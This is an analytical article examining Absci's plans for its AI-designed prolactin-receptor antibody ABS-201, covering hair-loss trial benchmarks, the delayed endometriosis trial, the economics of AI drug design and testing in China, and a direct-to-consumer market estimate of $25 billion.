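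Absci's range appears to be the gain from the start of treatment, without subtracting the gain on placebo, which makes it look higher than anything in the table. Absci says it will measure regrowth against baseline, and by that measure the men on Veradermics' pill gained about 30 to 33 hairs. If placebo does as well in HEADLINE as it did in Veradermics' trial, a gain of 30 to 35 hairs on ABS-201 would be 23 to 28 over placebo. That would be an excellent result for a new kind of drug, but about the same as the result for a pill that has already been through a large trial.

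Gil Blum, an analyst at the bank Needham, asked on the August call whether Veradermics' results in women had raised the bar. McClain replied that they showed how poor the standard of care still was. That answer is hard to reconcile with Absci's own target, because Veradermics has already achieved in men roughly what Jonasson called a home run.

Comparisons between these trials are approximate. The finasteride researchers counted all visible hairs in a fairly large circle, while the minoxidil researchers counted non-vellus hairs. The trials also differed in length and in how bald the men were. High-dose oral minoxidil is itself an uncertain benchmark. The 2020 trial that found a gain of 35 hairs was small and open label, and a later randomised trial in 90 men found the same 5 mg pill no better than minoxidil solution.

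Two other companies have reported positive Phase 3 results for drugs that men put on the scalp. Kintor's pyrilutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor, met its main goal in a trial in men, and in March 2026 the company was preparing to apply for approval in China, according to BioWorld. In December 2025 Cosmo reported that clascoterone, which blocks the same receptor, showed improvements over placebo of 539 percent in one trial and 168 percent in the other. Percentages like these can be misleading when the placebo group hardly changes. If men on placebo gained two hairs, an improvement of 539 percent would be about 11 more hairs.

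ABS-201 could match a minoxidil pill on hair count and still be the better product if its effect lasted after treatment. Somaratne acknowledged that neither the 13-week nor the 26-week results will show whether it does, and said that the safety follow-up would probably give the first indication. But participants attend the clinic for only about a year, and the drug may not be gone by then. After injections at the start, week 8 and week 16, the body would still contain about an eighth of a dose at week 52, which might be why any new hair was still there. Absci assumes in its market estimates that hair lasts for two or three years after one course, but showing this would take a much longer study.

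### The delay to the endometriosis trial

STORYLINE, Absci's Phase 2 trial in endometriosis, will start at least six months later than planned. In December 2025 the company expected to start the trial in the last quarter of 2026 and have interim results in the second half of 2027. Somaratne told Pharmaceutical Technology in June 2026 that Absci would start a global trial by the end of the year, and the company repeated that date on August 11. Three months later it moved the start to mid-2027, according to Ryder.

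Absci now wants to review the data from HEADLINE before it picks the doses for STORYLINE, which is apparently why the date changed. It had planned to rely on the single-dose results, which it already had when it repeated the old date in August. Ryder didn't explain in the summary why the plan changed.

Waiting for the repeated-dose data is sensible if they improve the choice of dose for the endometriosis trial. A poor choice could ruin that trial. In HMI-115's Phase 2 trial, only the highest dose reduced period pain significantly more than placebo. HEADLINE should show how ABS-201 builds up in the body over several injections and whether people tolerate it. It can't show which dose relieves endometriosis pain, which may differ from the best dose for hair. Its repeated-dose groups also contain only men and postmenopausal women, while most women who need treatment for endometriosis still have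 periods.

The delay also undercuts Absci's plan to focus on endometriosis first, since the full hair-loss results should now arrive before the endometriosis trial begins. If STORYLINE takes as long to produce interim results as Absci first planned, those results will probably come in 2028, the same year Hope Medicine expects the main Phase 3 results for HMI-115. Lilly, which has a seat on the endometriosis board, will have to wait longer than it could have expected in June for evidence on endometriosis, the use of ABS-201 it seems to care about most.

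## The argument for owning the drug instead of licensing the software

McClain thinks Absci would have a poor future if it kept designing antibodies for other companies and left the long, expensive trials to them. As Lazarus reports the argument, AI design tools are becoming cheaper and easier to get, so drug makers will pay less to license them, and a company that wants bargaining power will have to own drugs. McClain also thinks owning drugs has become affordable. Absci hopes that designing drugs with AI and testing them in China will cut the cost of getting from a target to Phase 2 proof of concept from $150 million to between $15 million and $20 million.

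Around the start of 2023, McClain told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that Absci would take its own drugs to proof of concept and then license or sell them to other companies. Absci now intends to bring ABS-201 to market, which is much more expensive.

### Are design tools getting cheap?

The basic tools are getting cheaper. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, says that AI training costs have been falling about tenfold a year, and that the price of made-to-order DNA fell from $25 a base in 1999 to about $0.30 in 2025. Encoding the binding regions of an antibody takes roughly 700 bases, so the DNA for 100 designs would have cost about $1.75 million in 1999 and about $21,000 in 2025.

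Much of the software is free, including RFantibody and Boltz-1, on which Absci built part of Origin-1. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech argues in *前OpenAI员工闯入制药圈，创办只做软件不建管线的轻资产AI公司* (2026) that structure prediction is becoming a commodity. Most of the protein structures used to train these models are public, so a rival with enough money and computing power can catch up.

Absci's accounts also seem to support McClain. The company reported earning $318,000 from partners in the second quarter of 2026, and Ryder put its third-quarter revenue at $0.30 million. That makes about $0.8 million for the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.2 million in the same months of 2025 and $3.9 million in 2024. The partnerships have had some technical success, though it has brought in little money so far. According to MarketBeat, McClain said Absci had designed a highly specific antibody for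 the Spanish drug maker Almirall against an ion channel, a notoriously hard type of target.

Chai Discovery is a counterexample. It sells design software, has promised never to develop its own drugs, and raised $400 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $3.8 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models* lists Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis as customers and puts Chai's total funding above $600 million, all raised since 2024. Absci, which owns a drug in human trials, had a market value of $1.65 billion in November, less than half of Chai's valuation.

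Two of Chai's four founders came from Absci. Joshua Meier, Chai's chief executive, became Absci's chief AI officer in 2023 and led its work on generating antibodies from scratch, according to DeepTech. Matthew McPartlon, Chai's chief technology officer, also worked there. Absci's low partner revenue may therefore reflect its own circumstances more than the market for design software. Absci has also been shifting money and attention to its own drugs, and partnership revenue is uneven because much of it depends on a few milestone payments.

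Chai's $3.8 billion valuation, though, is only a forecast of large profits later. If that figure includes the new money, investors bought about a tenth of the company. Chai hasn't published its revenue, but DeepTech cites an industry guess that Lilly pays it tens of millions of dollars a year. If that is right, Lilly alone pays Chai several times what all of Absci's partners paid Absci in 2025. But McClain's claim is about future prices, and drug makers can push those down because they tend to sign up several design companies at once and see which does best. Lilly, for example, uses Chai's software and also has agreements with Isomorphic Labs and Insilico.

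Chai tries to stay ahead of the free tools and make itself hard to replace. It released its first model openly but has kept later ones closed, and it trains private versions for Lilly and Pfizer on their unpublished data. A customer that switched suppliers would lose a model built on its own experiments. Mikael Dolsten, Pfizer's former chief scientist, argues that customers also trust a supplier more if it has no competing drugs. Dolsten sits on Chai's board, so he isn't neutral, but a drug maker might well hesitate to share its plans with a potential rival.

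Most of the field is developing both software and drugs, a mixture DeepTech describes as the industry consensus. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and said it would spend the money on both its design engine and its own drug candidates (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Lazarus lists two other rivals that raised far more private money than Absci did in its offering: Earendil Labs, a US-Chinese company that raised $787 million in March, and Xaira Therapeutics, which started with $1 billion before it had a drug in trials. Investors seem to agree with McClain that owning drugs is worthwhile, but they still seem to value software.

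The first premise holds for ordinary design tools, which are getting cheap, and a company with nothing better to sell should expect its fees to fall. Companies with the best tools still win large contracts, though it is too early to tell how long that will last.

### ABS-101, a fast drug that Absci didn't keep

Absci's best evidence for speed is ABS-101, its antibody for inflammatory bowel disease. McClain said that AI had brought it into human trials in just over 24 months instead of the usual five years, and for $15 million instead of $50 million to $100 million, according to JikGuard's *This AI-designed drug for IBD was just given to human subjects*. Two years is fast by any standard, but both comparisons rely on McClain's own figures for a typical program, and it isn't clear whether the $15 million includes any of the cost of building Absci's models and laboratory.

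ABS-101's target, TL1A, was already well known. Merck agreed to pay about $10.8 billion for Prometheus Biosciences in 2023, mainly to get its TL1A antibody, and later that year Roche agreed to pay $7.1 billion for another company with a TL1A antibody. Both antibodies already had encouraging Phase 2 results, so a later antibody like ABS-101 had to be noticeably better, for example by needing fewer injections.

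In November 2025, Absci reported interim Phase 1 results for ABS-101, with no serious adverse events and a longer half-life than the first generation of TL1A antibodies. But the drug did not surpass the next generation, according to Quartr's *Absci (ABSI) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Absci decided not to run any later trials itself and offered the drug to partners. It moved the money to ABS-201, particularly the endometriosis program it announced the same day.

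Dropping ABS-101 was probably sensible, and the loss would have been worse if the program had been expensive. But ABS-101 also shows that speed can be worth little when other companies are fast too. Absci used AI to develop a safe, long-lasting antibody against a good target, and still didn't want to pay for the next trial. More than a year after the interim results, it has not announced a buyer.

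### How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the standard count of success rates, from the Boston Consulting Group, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1 and about 40 percent in Phase 2. The historical Phase 1 rate is about 50 percent, according to ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, and 40 percent is normal for Phase 2. At those rates, the chance of passing both phases rises from about 20 percent to 34 percent.

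That would be a real improvement, if it holds up. But the numbers are very small, with 21 successes among 24 molecules in Phase 1 and four among ten in Phase 2. The true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The Phase 1 rate is more certain, but AI may not account for all of it. Many of these companies chose well-studied targets, for which other researchers had already found the main safety problems. A small company with one or two drugs also has a strong incentive to continue after a mediocre Phase 1 result. ABS-101 is hard to classify in any such count because it has passed its safety test so far, yet its owner gave up on developing it alone.

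Reports from 2026 mostly repeat the 2024 figures. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis by PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, that gives the same Phase 1 success rate of 80 to 90 percent. The identical range suggests that PitchBook's figure may not come from an independent count. In July, DeepTech counted more than 173 AI-derived programs in development and no approved drug. The rates are also almost no evidence of how well the newest design models work. For example, one of Chai's investors says that Chai's partners expect the first drugs from their collaboration to enter trials only by the end of 2027.

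Rentosertib, a pill from Insilico, is probably the best single case for AI. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a double-blind Phase 2a trial in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dose schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

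| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 |
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 |

A gain of almost 100 mL is striking, because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity, and existing drugs only slow the loss. But the intervals overlap, and in groups of 17 or 18, a few unusual patients can shift the average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years. According to a survey of the field by IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, the trial's researchers cautioned that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. IntuitionLabs also reports that Insilico had announced and registered a Phase 3 trial by mid-2026.

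Rentosertib also shows that AI saves time in the early stages of drug development. Insilico took only about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a candidate molecule. Trials in people were under way by early 2022, but the drug took another four years to reach Phase 3, because researchers still have to recruit, treat and follow up patients however quickly a drug is designed.

Zasocitinib is further ahead, but people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. It is a pill for psoriasis that blocks TYK2, an enzyme in immune signalling. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that two Phase 3 trials had met their main goals. More than half of the patients on the drug improved their psoriasis score by at least 90 percent after 16 weeks, and about 30 percent had completely clear skin.

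The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger, whose central method uses the physics of atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind. Chemists had been developing such calculations for decades before generative AI. Machine learning can help choose which molecules to run these demanding calculations on, but no model invented the drug from scratch. TYK2 was also a proven target, since the FDA had approved another drug against it in 2022. If zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, AI has already succeeded in Phase 3. ProMarket takes the stricter view that the first AI-designed drugs are only now reaching Phase 3. The stricter definition seems better here, because Absci's argument is about generative AI making drug design cheap, and zasocitinib is mostly a success for computational chemistry.

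Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than placebo against itch and inflammation in a Phase 2a trial in 2023, and the company cut about half its staff. In 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit faded with longer follow-up. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Schrödinger's software had also helped to design zasocitinib, so good software does not prevent bad outcomes in patients.

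Nearly all of these drugs are small molecules. Antibodies have even less of a track record. The most advanced example is probably GB-0895, a long-acting asthma antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI and took into Phase 3 at the end of 2025. Like ABS-201, it acts on a target that others had found and is meant to compete on convenience.

AI-designed drugs are quick to make, as McClain says, and perhaps less likely to fail in Phase 1, but nobody has shown that they work more often once they reach patients. This matters a great deal for a company that wants to own drugs, because most drugs fail in Phase 2.

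### The $15–20 million claim

The claimed saving on reaching proof of concept is 87 to 90 percent. If a normal program costs $150 million, including $50 million to $100 million to get the drug into the clinic, then its trials cost the other $50 million to $100 million. The claimed saving would reduce the total to about $15 million to $20 million. By McClain's figures, ABS-101 used up $15 million before its first human dose. A similar drug would have at most $5 million left for Phase 1 and Phase 2 together, so its trials would have to be at least 90 percent cheaper than usual.

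Trials in China are cheaper, but not by that much. Estimates of the saving vary widely, but many fall between a third and two thirds, and the table uses half.

| Stage | Usual cost, from McClain's figures | AI design, trials at half price | Absci's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the clinic | $50–100 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Trials up to proof of concept | $50–100 million | $25–50 million | $0–5 million |
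| Total | $150 million | $40–65 million | $15–20 million |

A total of $40 million to $65 million would still be an excellent result, but it is two to four times the $15 million to $20 million that Absci claims. Absci's figure isn't impossible for an easy drug in an easy disease, because design could get even cheaper and some trials are much smaller than others, but it's a poor guess for the average drug.

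Lower staff pay and hospital charges explain part of the saving in China. Much of the speed comes from recruitment. Large Chinese hospitals see so many patients that a trial can fill up at a few sites, which means fewer contracts and less travel for the people who check the data. Hope Medicine's hair-loss trial needed only one hospital in Beijing. Patients may also be keener to join if they couldn't otherwise get a new drug.

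China's regulator has also become faster. Since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 it offered a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs. But the FDA normally has 30 calendar days, so China's advantage does not come from official review. Chinese hospitals can start some small studies with little involvement from the national regulator, but these are mostly of cell and gene therapies. A new antibody like ABS-201 would normally have to go through the full process.

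Absci has not run any trial of ABS-201 in China. HEADLINE's clinics are all in Australia, and Absci has described its endometriosis trial only as global. Most early trials in Australia need approval from an ethics committee and a notification to the regulator, which does no separate scientific review. Companies with annual turnover below A$20 million can also claim back 43.5 percent of eligible research spending, and Absci's revenue seems low enough to qualify. Hair loss is also unusually convenient to study, because participants are plentiful and otherwise healthy, and the main equipment is a camera. If ABS-201 turns out to have been cheap to test, this will probably have helped more than anything to do with China.

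Absci's accounts suggest that developing ABS-201 costs more than $20 million. The company spent $81.4 million on research and development in 2025, $41.9 million in the first half of 2026 and $23.6 million in the third quarter, or about $147 million in 21 months. That total also covers ABS-101, the cancer antibodies, work for partners and the AI platform, and Absci doesn't break it down by drug in its results. But ABS-201 could have cost $20 million or less in that time only if it made up less than 14 percent of the total, in a period when Absci was shifting resources towards it. The total also excludes what Absci spent on the drug before 2025 and the cost of the rest of the trial.

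This doesn't refute the claim, because the claim depends on trials in China and ABS-201's took place elsewhere. But the claim has no example to support it either. McClain has said the coming results should help show whether Absci can bring an antibody to the clinic "faster and cheaper", MarketBeat reported. Hair counts can't show that, though a breakdown of what Absci spent on ABS-201 could.

Absci's choices also cast doubt on the idea that it can get a drug to proof of concept for $20 million. At that price, the $173.7 million in cash and securities it had at the end of September would pay for eight programs. But it has put most of its effort into one antibody and is looking for partners for ABS-101 and, according to Quartr, its two cancer antibodies.

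### Taking Chinese data to the FDA

A company that tests its drug in China may have to repeat some of the work to sell it in the US. The FDA accepts foreign trials, including ones it didn't oversee, if they were well designed, followed international standards for ethics and record-keeping, and are open to its inspectors. If an application relies only on foreign data, the company must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

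Lilly licensed the cancer antibody sintilimab from the Chinese company Innovent and asked the FDA to approve it for lung cancer based on a trial run entirely in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that Lilly should run another trial first, and the agency turned the drug down the next month. The trial had enrolled only Chinese patients and had compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, which was no longer the usual treatment in the US. In 2023 the FDA did approve another Chinese cancer antibody, toripalimab, mainly on data from Asia, but it was for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the US and had no approved immunotherapy there.

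Using China only for the early trials avoids most of this problem. Absci already wants to run global Phase 3 trials, and a Phase 2 result mainly has to convince the company, its investors and possible partners that the drug works. The FDA would still have to find the early data good enough to let Phase 3 begin, and with ABS-201 it will be reviewing data from Australia. A gain in hairs per square centimetre in a Chinese trial might not carry over exactly elsewhere, because East Asian hair tends to be thicker and less dense than European hair, and pattern baldness is less common among East Asians.

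Current rules don't forbid an American company from testing a drug in China, though American policy has been getting less friendly to Chinese biotechnology. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, bars federal agencies from buying from certain "biotechnology companies of concern" and from contractors that use them for federal work. The White House budget office has until mid-December 2026 to publish the first list of those companies. A drug maker that hoped to sell to the military health system, for example, would want to avoid listed companies. This would hardly matter for a baldness injection that people buy with their own money, but it could matter more for an endometriosis drug.

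Other restrictions cover data and cells leaving the US. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to China, with exemptions for some clinical research. In June 2025 the FDA said it would stop new trials that send Americans' cells to China for genetic engineering. Neither measure would stop an antibody trial in Chinese volunteers. China also requires foreign companies to have a Chinese partner and official clearance to use many kinds of human samples and genetic data collected there.

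The larger risk is that the rules will change halfway through a program. In September 2025, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was discussing a draft order that would subject licensing deals for Chinese drugs to national-security review and require the FDA to examine Chinese trial data more strictly. Because a program takes years, a company that chose China for its low costs could find at the end that its data had become harder to use.

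### Who gets the profit

Owning a successful drug pays far better than helping to design it. DeepTech estimates that if a drug sells $1 billion a year, a company that only supplied the design software would usually get $5 million to $50 million. By the same estimate, a company that owned the drug and then licensed it out could keep 5 to 20 percent of the value, or $50 million to $200 million if that means a share of sales. IntuitionLabs reports that Insilico got $115 million upfront in its March 2026 deal with Lilly, which was for drugs rather than software. Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib after Phase 2. Schrödinger, the software company behind the drug, got a small part of that, and even that came mainly from its shares in Nimbus.

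These are all successes, however. At the Boston Consulting Group's success rates of about 85 percent in Phase 1 and 40 percent in Phase 2, and an assumed 60 percent in Phase 3, a drug that enters trials has about a 20 percent chance of passing all three phases. A company that owns one such drug has the same chance of earning anything from it. A software company whose customers are testing ten such drugs has about an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds, if their outcomes are independent.

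The average income isn't obviously better for the owner either. On DeepTech's figures, one owned drug with a 20 percent chance of success is worth an average of $10 million to $40 million a year. Ten customers' drugs with the same chance are worth $10 million to $100 million a year to the software company, and the customers pay for the trials. Owning earns more if the software company has few customers or if its fees collapse, as McClain expects. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, and it suits Absci, which has had less than $1 million in partner revenue so far this year, better than it suits Chai.

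If AI makes good antibodies cheap to design, it makes them cheap for Absci's rivals too, which weakens McClain's argument in a way the Fortune article doesn't explore. A patent can protect ABS-201 and perhaps close relatives, but other companies can usually design a different antibody against the same target. If Absci shows that blocking the prolactin receptor regrows hair, it will have paid to prove the idea for its rivals as well, and Hope Medicine already has an antibody that has been through Phase 2 trials. Competition of this kind already exists for TL1A, where ABS-101 was among the latecomers. Cheap design therefore lowers the value of owning an ordinary drug as well as the price of software. Evidence from human trials and a head start of several years remain scarce, and both cost a lot of money to get.

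McClain's conclusion is reasonable, but the support for it is rather weak. Design is getting cheaper, and AI does seem to shorten the time to a first trial. Owning drugs would be safe for a small company if they succeeded often enough and cost only $15 million to $20 million each to test properly, but there is much less evidence for those claims. At that price, Absci could own eight or ten drugs and expect a few to succeed in Phase 2. But it seems to be paying so much more that it can afford only one serious attempt at a time.

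McClain's older plan to sell or license each drug after proof of concept fits the argument better, because development becomes expensive after that point. If Absci takes ABS-201 through Phase 3 itself, it will almost certainly have to raise more money before the drug reaches the market, even if everything goes well.

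## Selling injections directly to consumers

The last part of McClain's plan, which he summed up to Lazarus as "AI, China, and DTC", is to sell ABS-201 more or less directly to the people who use it. Lilly has shown that a drug maker can sell an injection this way, and most people with hair loss already pay for their own treatment. Absci's estimate of a $25 billion US market is much harder to believe, because it assumes millions of people will pay thousands of dollars for a course when the older pills cost about $10 a month.

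### Consumer medicines

A consumer medicine is a drug that people seek out and often pay for themselves. It requires a prescription, unlike an over-the-counter product such as minoxidil foam. With an ordinary insured treatment, a doctor usually makes a diagnosis first, and an insurer pays much of the bill and influences which drug the patient gets.

Some patients pay for weight-loss drugs themselves. Some US insurance plans cover Zepbound, but others don't or have stopped. In 2025 CVS Caremark, the largest of the US companies that manage drug coverage for insurers, removed it from its standard list of covered drugs. Zepbound's sales still reached nearly $3.6 billion in the third quarter of that year, up 185 percent, and Fierce Pharma's *Lilly's Zepbound, Mounjaro show out with $10B quarter despite CVS formulary hitch* attributes this partly to Lilly's direct sales channel. Outside the US,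 people with obesity who paid for the drug themselves accounted for 75 percent of Mounjaro's revenue that quarter, according to the research firm Close Concerns.

Hair loss is a clearer case for selling directly to consumers. Medicare's drug benefit excludes hair-growth drugs by law, and private insurers mostly treat baldness as cosmetic. People can also see their own hair loss and decide when to treat it.

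Endometriosis treatment is much closer to ordinary insured medicine. Women may look for relief on their own, but Absci's planned trial requires a surgical diagnosis, which they can't get online. Selling one antibody for both conditions could also cause a pricing problem, because insurers would object to paying more for endometriosis if Absci sold it cheaply for hair loss. McClain seems aware of the general problem. In *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he said Absci was positioning ABS-202, its other prolactin-receptor antibody, for diseases "where there may be pricing differences".

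### How LillyDirect works

Lilly opened LillyDirect, its direct sales channel, in January 2024. Patients need a prescription, either from their own doctor or from an independent telehealth service linked on the site. The prescriber sends it to a pharmacy that works with Lilly. The patient pays the cash price, and the pharmacy ships the drug in cold packaging. Since late 2025, patients have also been able to pick up Zepbound at Walmart pharmacies.

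In March 2025 the cash price was $349 to $699 a month, depending on the dose, compared with a list price of $1,086 for the usual injector pens, according to Michigan Public (2025). Buyers couldn't charge the discounted version to their insurance. It also came in vials, so they had to draw up each dose with a syringe. Lilly cut the price to $299 to $449 in December 2025, according to Zacks' *LLY Lowers Prices of Zepbound Vials for Cash Buyers on DTC Website*. Lilly later added a pen for cash buyers.

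The $299 price is for the starting dose, which patients normally take for only the first month. At $449 a month, a year of treatment costs $5,388. That is 59 percent below the list price, but Lilly's revenue per sale falls by less than that, because US drug makers usually pay large rebates to insurers and the companies that manage their drug coverage.

More than a million patients got Lilly drugs through LillyDirect in 2025, according to Eli Lilly. One in three people who started a branded weight-loss drug that year had a prescription for the self-pay vials. Paying cash has become a common way to start treatment, though the figure covers only new patients and doesn't measure how much of Lilly's revenue comes from the channel.

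### What Absci plans

Absci wants to begin with doctors. On the company's March call, Jonasson said that about 80 percent of consumers seek hair treatments from dermatologists, plastic surgeons and med spas (MarketBeat, *Absci Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). These have more than 30,000 locations in the US, and Absci has begun to build relationships with them. It would then sell directly to consumers, with help from social media and brand-building (Quartr, *Absci (ABSI) 25th Annual Needham Virtual Healthcare Conference summary*, 2026). Its model is Botox, which has kept its customers for decades despite competition.

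The plan already affects which drugs Absci develops. When the company stopped funding its two cancer antibodies in May 2026, McClain said that cancer drugs don't fit the way it wants to sell ABS-201. In November the company hired Gerry Muhle as chief commercial officer. Muhle came from Galderma, a Swiss skin-care company that sells Dysport, a rival to Botox, and has launched prescription biologics, as Ryder noted. That background suits the plan well, though Absci doesn't expect approval until around 2030.

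LillyDirect is an imperfect model for Absci. A Zepbound customer pays every month, while an ABS-201 customer would pay for one course and, if the drug works as hoped, buy nothing more for two or three years. Absci would therefore have to keep finding new customers, and advertising for them can be expensive. AbbVie spent more than $300 million on US television advertising for one antibody, Skyrizi, in 2024, far more than the cash and securities Absci held at the end of September 2026.

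Lilly could help with this, and Lazarus described direct sales as a goal the companies share. But neither company has announced a plan to sell ABS-201 through LillyDirect.

### Have GLP-1 drugs made injections ordinary?

Lazarus wrote that GLP-1 drugs have "made injecting yourself unremarkable", and there is good evidence for this. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 12.4 percent of US adults said they had taken injectable drugs for weight loss, up from 5.8 percent in early 2024. Many of LillyDirect's customers even accepted a vial and syringe for a lower price.

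People who inject weight-loss drugs may not want other injections. For years, they had to inject the most effective ones. Novo Nordisk began selling a pill version of Wegovy, its weight-loss injection, in January 2026, at $149 a month for the starting dose. Lilly sells its own pill, orforglipron, and has also tested it as a follow-up to injections, which suggests the company didn't expect everyone to be happy injecting indefinitely. In that trial, people who switched from Zepbound to orforglipron regained only about 5 kg on average over the next year.

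Zepbound still has an advantage over orforglipron because it works better. At the highest doses, people lost about 21 percent of their weight on Zepbound in 72 weeks and about 11 percent on orforglipron, though in separate trials. ABS-201 may have no such advantage, since Absci's target for hair growth is roughly what a minoxidil pill already achieves. It would then have to compete on convenience and on how long the hair lasts.

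Three injections in six months could be more convenient than taking a pill every day. In a survey that Absci commissioned, 92 percent of men and 89 percent of women who already took hair-loss pills such as minoxidil said they were very or extremely likely to ask a health professional about ABS-201, according to MarketBeat. But the survey described a product whose effect lasts for years, and no trial has yet shown that ABS-201 works for that long.

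The drug would require so few injections that a dermatologist or nurse could give all of them. Absci would then hardly need people to be comfortable injecting themselves. Botox is a better precedent for this than Zepbound, because people were paying cash for cosmetic injections in clinics long before GLP-1 drugs became popular.

Investors seem to expect a boom in hair-loss drugs. By September 2026, Absci's shares had more than doubled during the year, and Veradermics' had risen nearly 500 percent since February, according to Insider Monkey's *Baldness Drug Stocks like Veradermics (MANE) and Absci (ABSI)*. But Veradermics, whose shares rose more, has a pill, which counts somewhat against the idea that the next boom will be in injections.

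### The $25 billion market

Absci's $25 billion estimate starts from Jonasson's figure of 15 to 18 million potential customers, or 5 to 9 million courses a year. He didn't give a price on the March call, but the estimate works out to about $2,800 to $5,000 per course.

The table assumes that 16.5 million people each buy a course every two and a half years, the midpoints of Absci's ranges. At $3,800 per course, this gives the company's total.

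| Assumption changed | Potential customers | Share who buy | Price per course | Sales a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 million | 100% | $3,800 | $25.1 billion |
| Half as many people | 8.25 million | 100% | $3,800 | $12.5 billion |
| Half of them buy | 16.5 million | 50% | $3,800 | $12.5 billion |
| Half the price | 16.5 million | 100% | $1,900 | $12.5 billion |
| All three halved | 8.25 million | 50% | $1,900 | $3.1 billion |
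| One in ten buys | 16.5 million | 10% | $3,800 | $2.5 billion |

The most doubtful assumption is that 100 percent of potential customers would buy. Absci calls its hair-loss figure a total addressable market, which means what the company would earn if they all did. Its endometriosis forecast, peak sales of more than $4 billion, is meant to estimate actual sales. Comparing the two makes hair loss look far more valuable than Absci's own assumptions justify.

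Worldwide sales of cosmetic Botox were about $2.7 billion in 2024, after more than 20 years on the market. Absci's US estimate of $25 billion is about nine times that. Even if ABS-201 only matched Botox's sales, it would be a major success for such a small company.

Absci based much of its estimate on the same survey of 610 people with pattern hair loss. Respondents were asked about a hypothetical product that took three injections, added about 35 hairs per square centimetre and lasted two and a half years. Among them, 87 percent of men and 69 percent of women said they were very or extremely likely to ask a health professional about it, which would not commit them to buying it. Jonasson said the survey also showed interest at a premium price, but he didn't say how many people would pay $3,800.

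Women may not be able to buy ABS-201 at first, because Absci plans to run its Phase 3 hair-loss trials in men. Absci's *ABS-201 KOL Seminar* (2025), an investor slide deck, reports that about 50 million American men and 30 million women have pattern hair loss. If potential customers split the same way, excluding women reduces the $25 billion figure to about $15.6 billion, without accounting for men who decline the drug.

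The assumption that regrown hair will last rests mainly on Bayer's macaques, which, according to the slides, still had theirs four years after treatment. But the monkeys got 40 mg per kilogram every two weeks for 28 weeks, which would be 3,200 mg per injection for an 80 kg person. The highest repeated dose in HEADLINE is 1,200 mg every eight weeks. ABS-201 stays in the body longer, so a lower dose may be enough, but nobody has shown that people would keep their hair for nearly as long.

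Absci's total assumes that the price and the number of buyers would stay the same however long the effect lasted. Under that assumption, a course that lasted 15 months instead of 30 would raise the total to $50 billion, because customers would need to buy more often. In reality, far fewer people would pay $3,800 for a course that lasted only 15 months.

Cheap competition is the other big problem. Generic finasteride often costs about $10 a month with a discount card, and generic minoxidil pills cost about the same. Two and a half years of either comes to around $300, less than a tenth of the $3,800 that Absci's estimate implies, and taking both would cost about $600. Hair transplant surgery commonly costs $5,000 to $15,000, and patients usually have to keep taking a daily drug to preserve the rest of their hair. Some people would certainly pay $3,800 to avoid both surgery and daily pills,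 but probably not most of the 16.5 million.

McClain said in May that ABS-201 is "not intended to compete with minoxidil", and Jonasson expects many people to use both. The combination could work medically because the drugs act in different ways. But customers who still take a daily pill lose much of the convenience that is supposed to justify the injection's price, and they would want evidence that adding the injection grows more hair than the pill alone.

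### One injection for hair and weight?

McClain suggested to Lazarus that Absci's drug might one day be combined with a GLP-1 drug and called the result "total vitality at an affordable price". Neither Absci nor Lilly has reported developing such a product.

The FDA's rule for combining prescription drugs in one product mainly requires that each drug contribute to the claimed effects and that the doses suit a significant group of patients who need both drugs at the same time. Companies usually test each drug's contribution by comparing the combination with each drug alone. Novo Nordisk, for example, tested CagriSema, a mixture of two weight-loss drugs, against each of its ingredients and a placebo in more than 3,400 people. A company combining ABS-201 with another drug would also have to show that neither drug interfered with the other and that the mixture stayed stable in the syringe.

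CagriSema was easier to design because patients take both ingredients once a week. Zepbound is also weekly, but Absci wants to give ABS-201 two or three times in six months. Combining them would replace three ABS-201 injections with 26 weekly shots, each containing a small amount of the drug. At HEADLINE's doses, three injections total 900 to 3,600 mg, or about 35 to 138 mg a week. A typical concentrated antibody solution holds 150 mg per millilitre, so each weekly dose would take up 0.2 to 0.9 mL. A Zepbound pen injects 0.5 mL. The lower doses could fit in a weekly shot, but the higher ones would need a larger injection.

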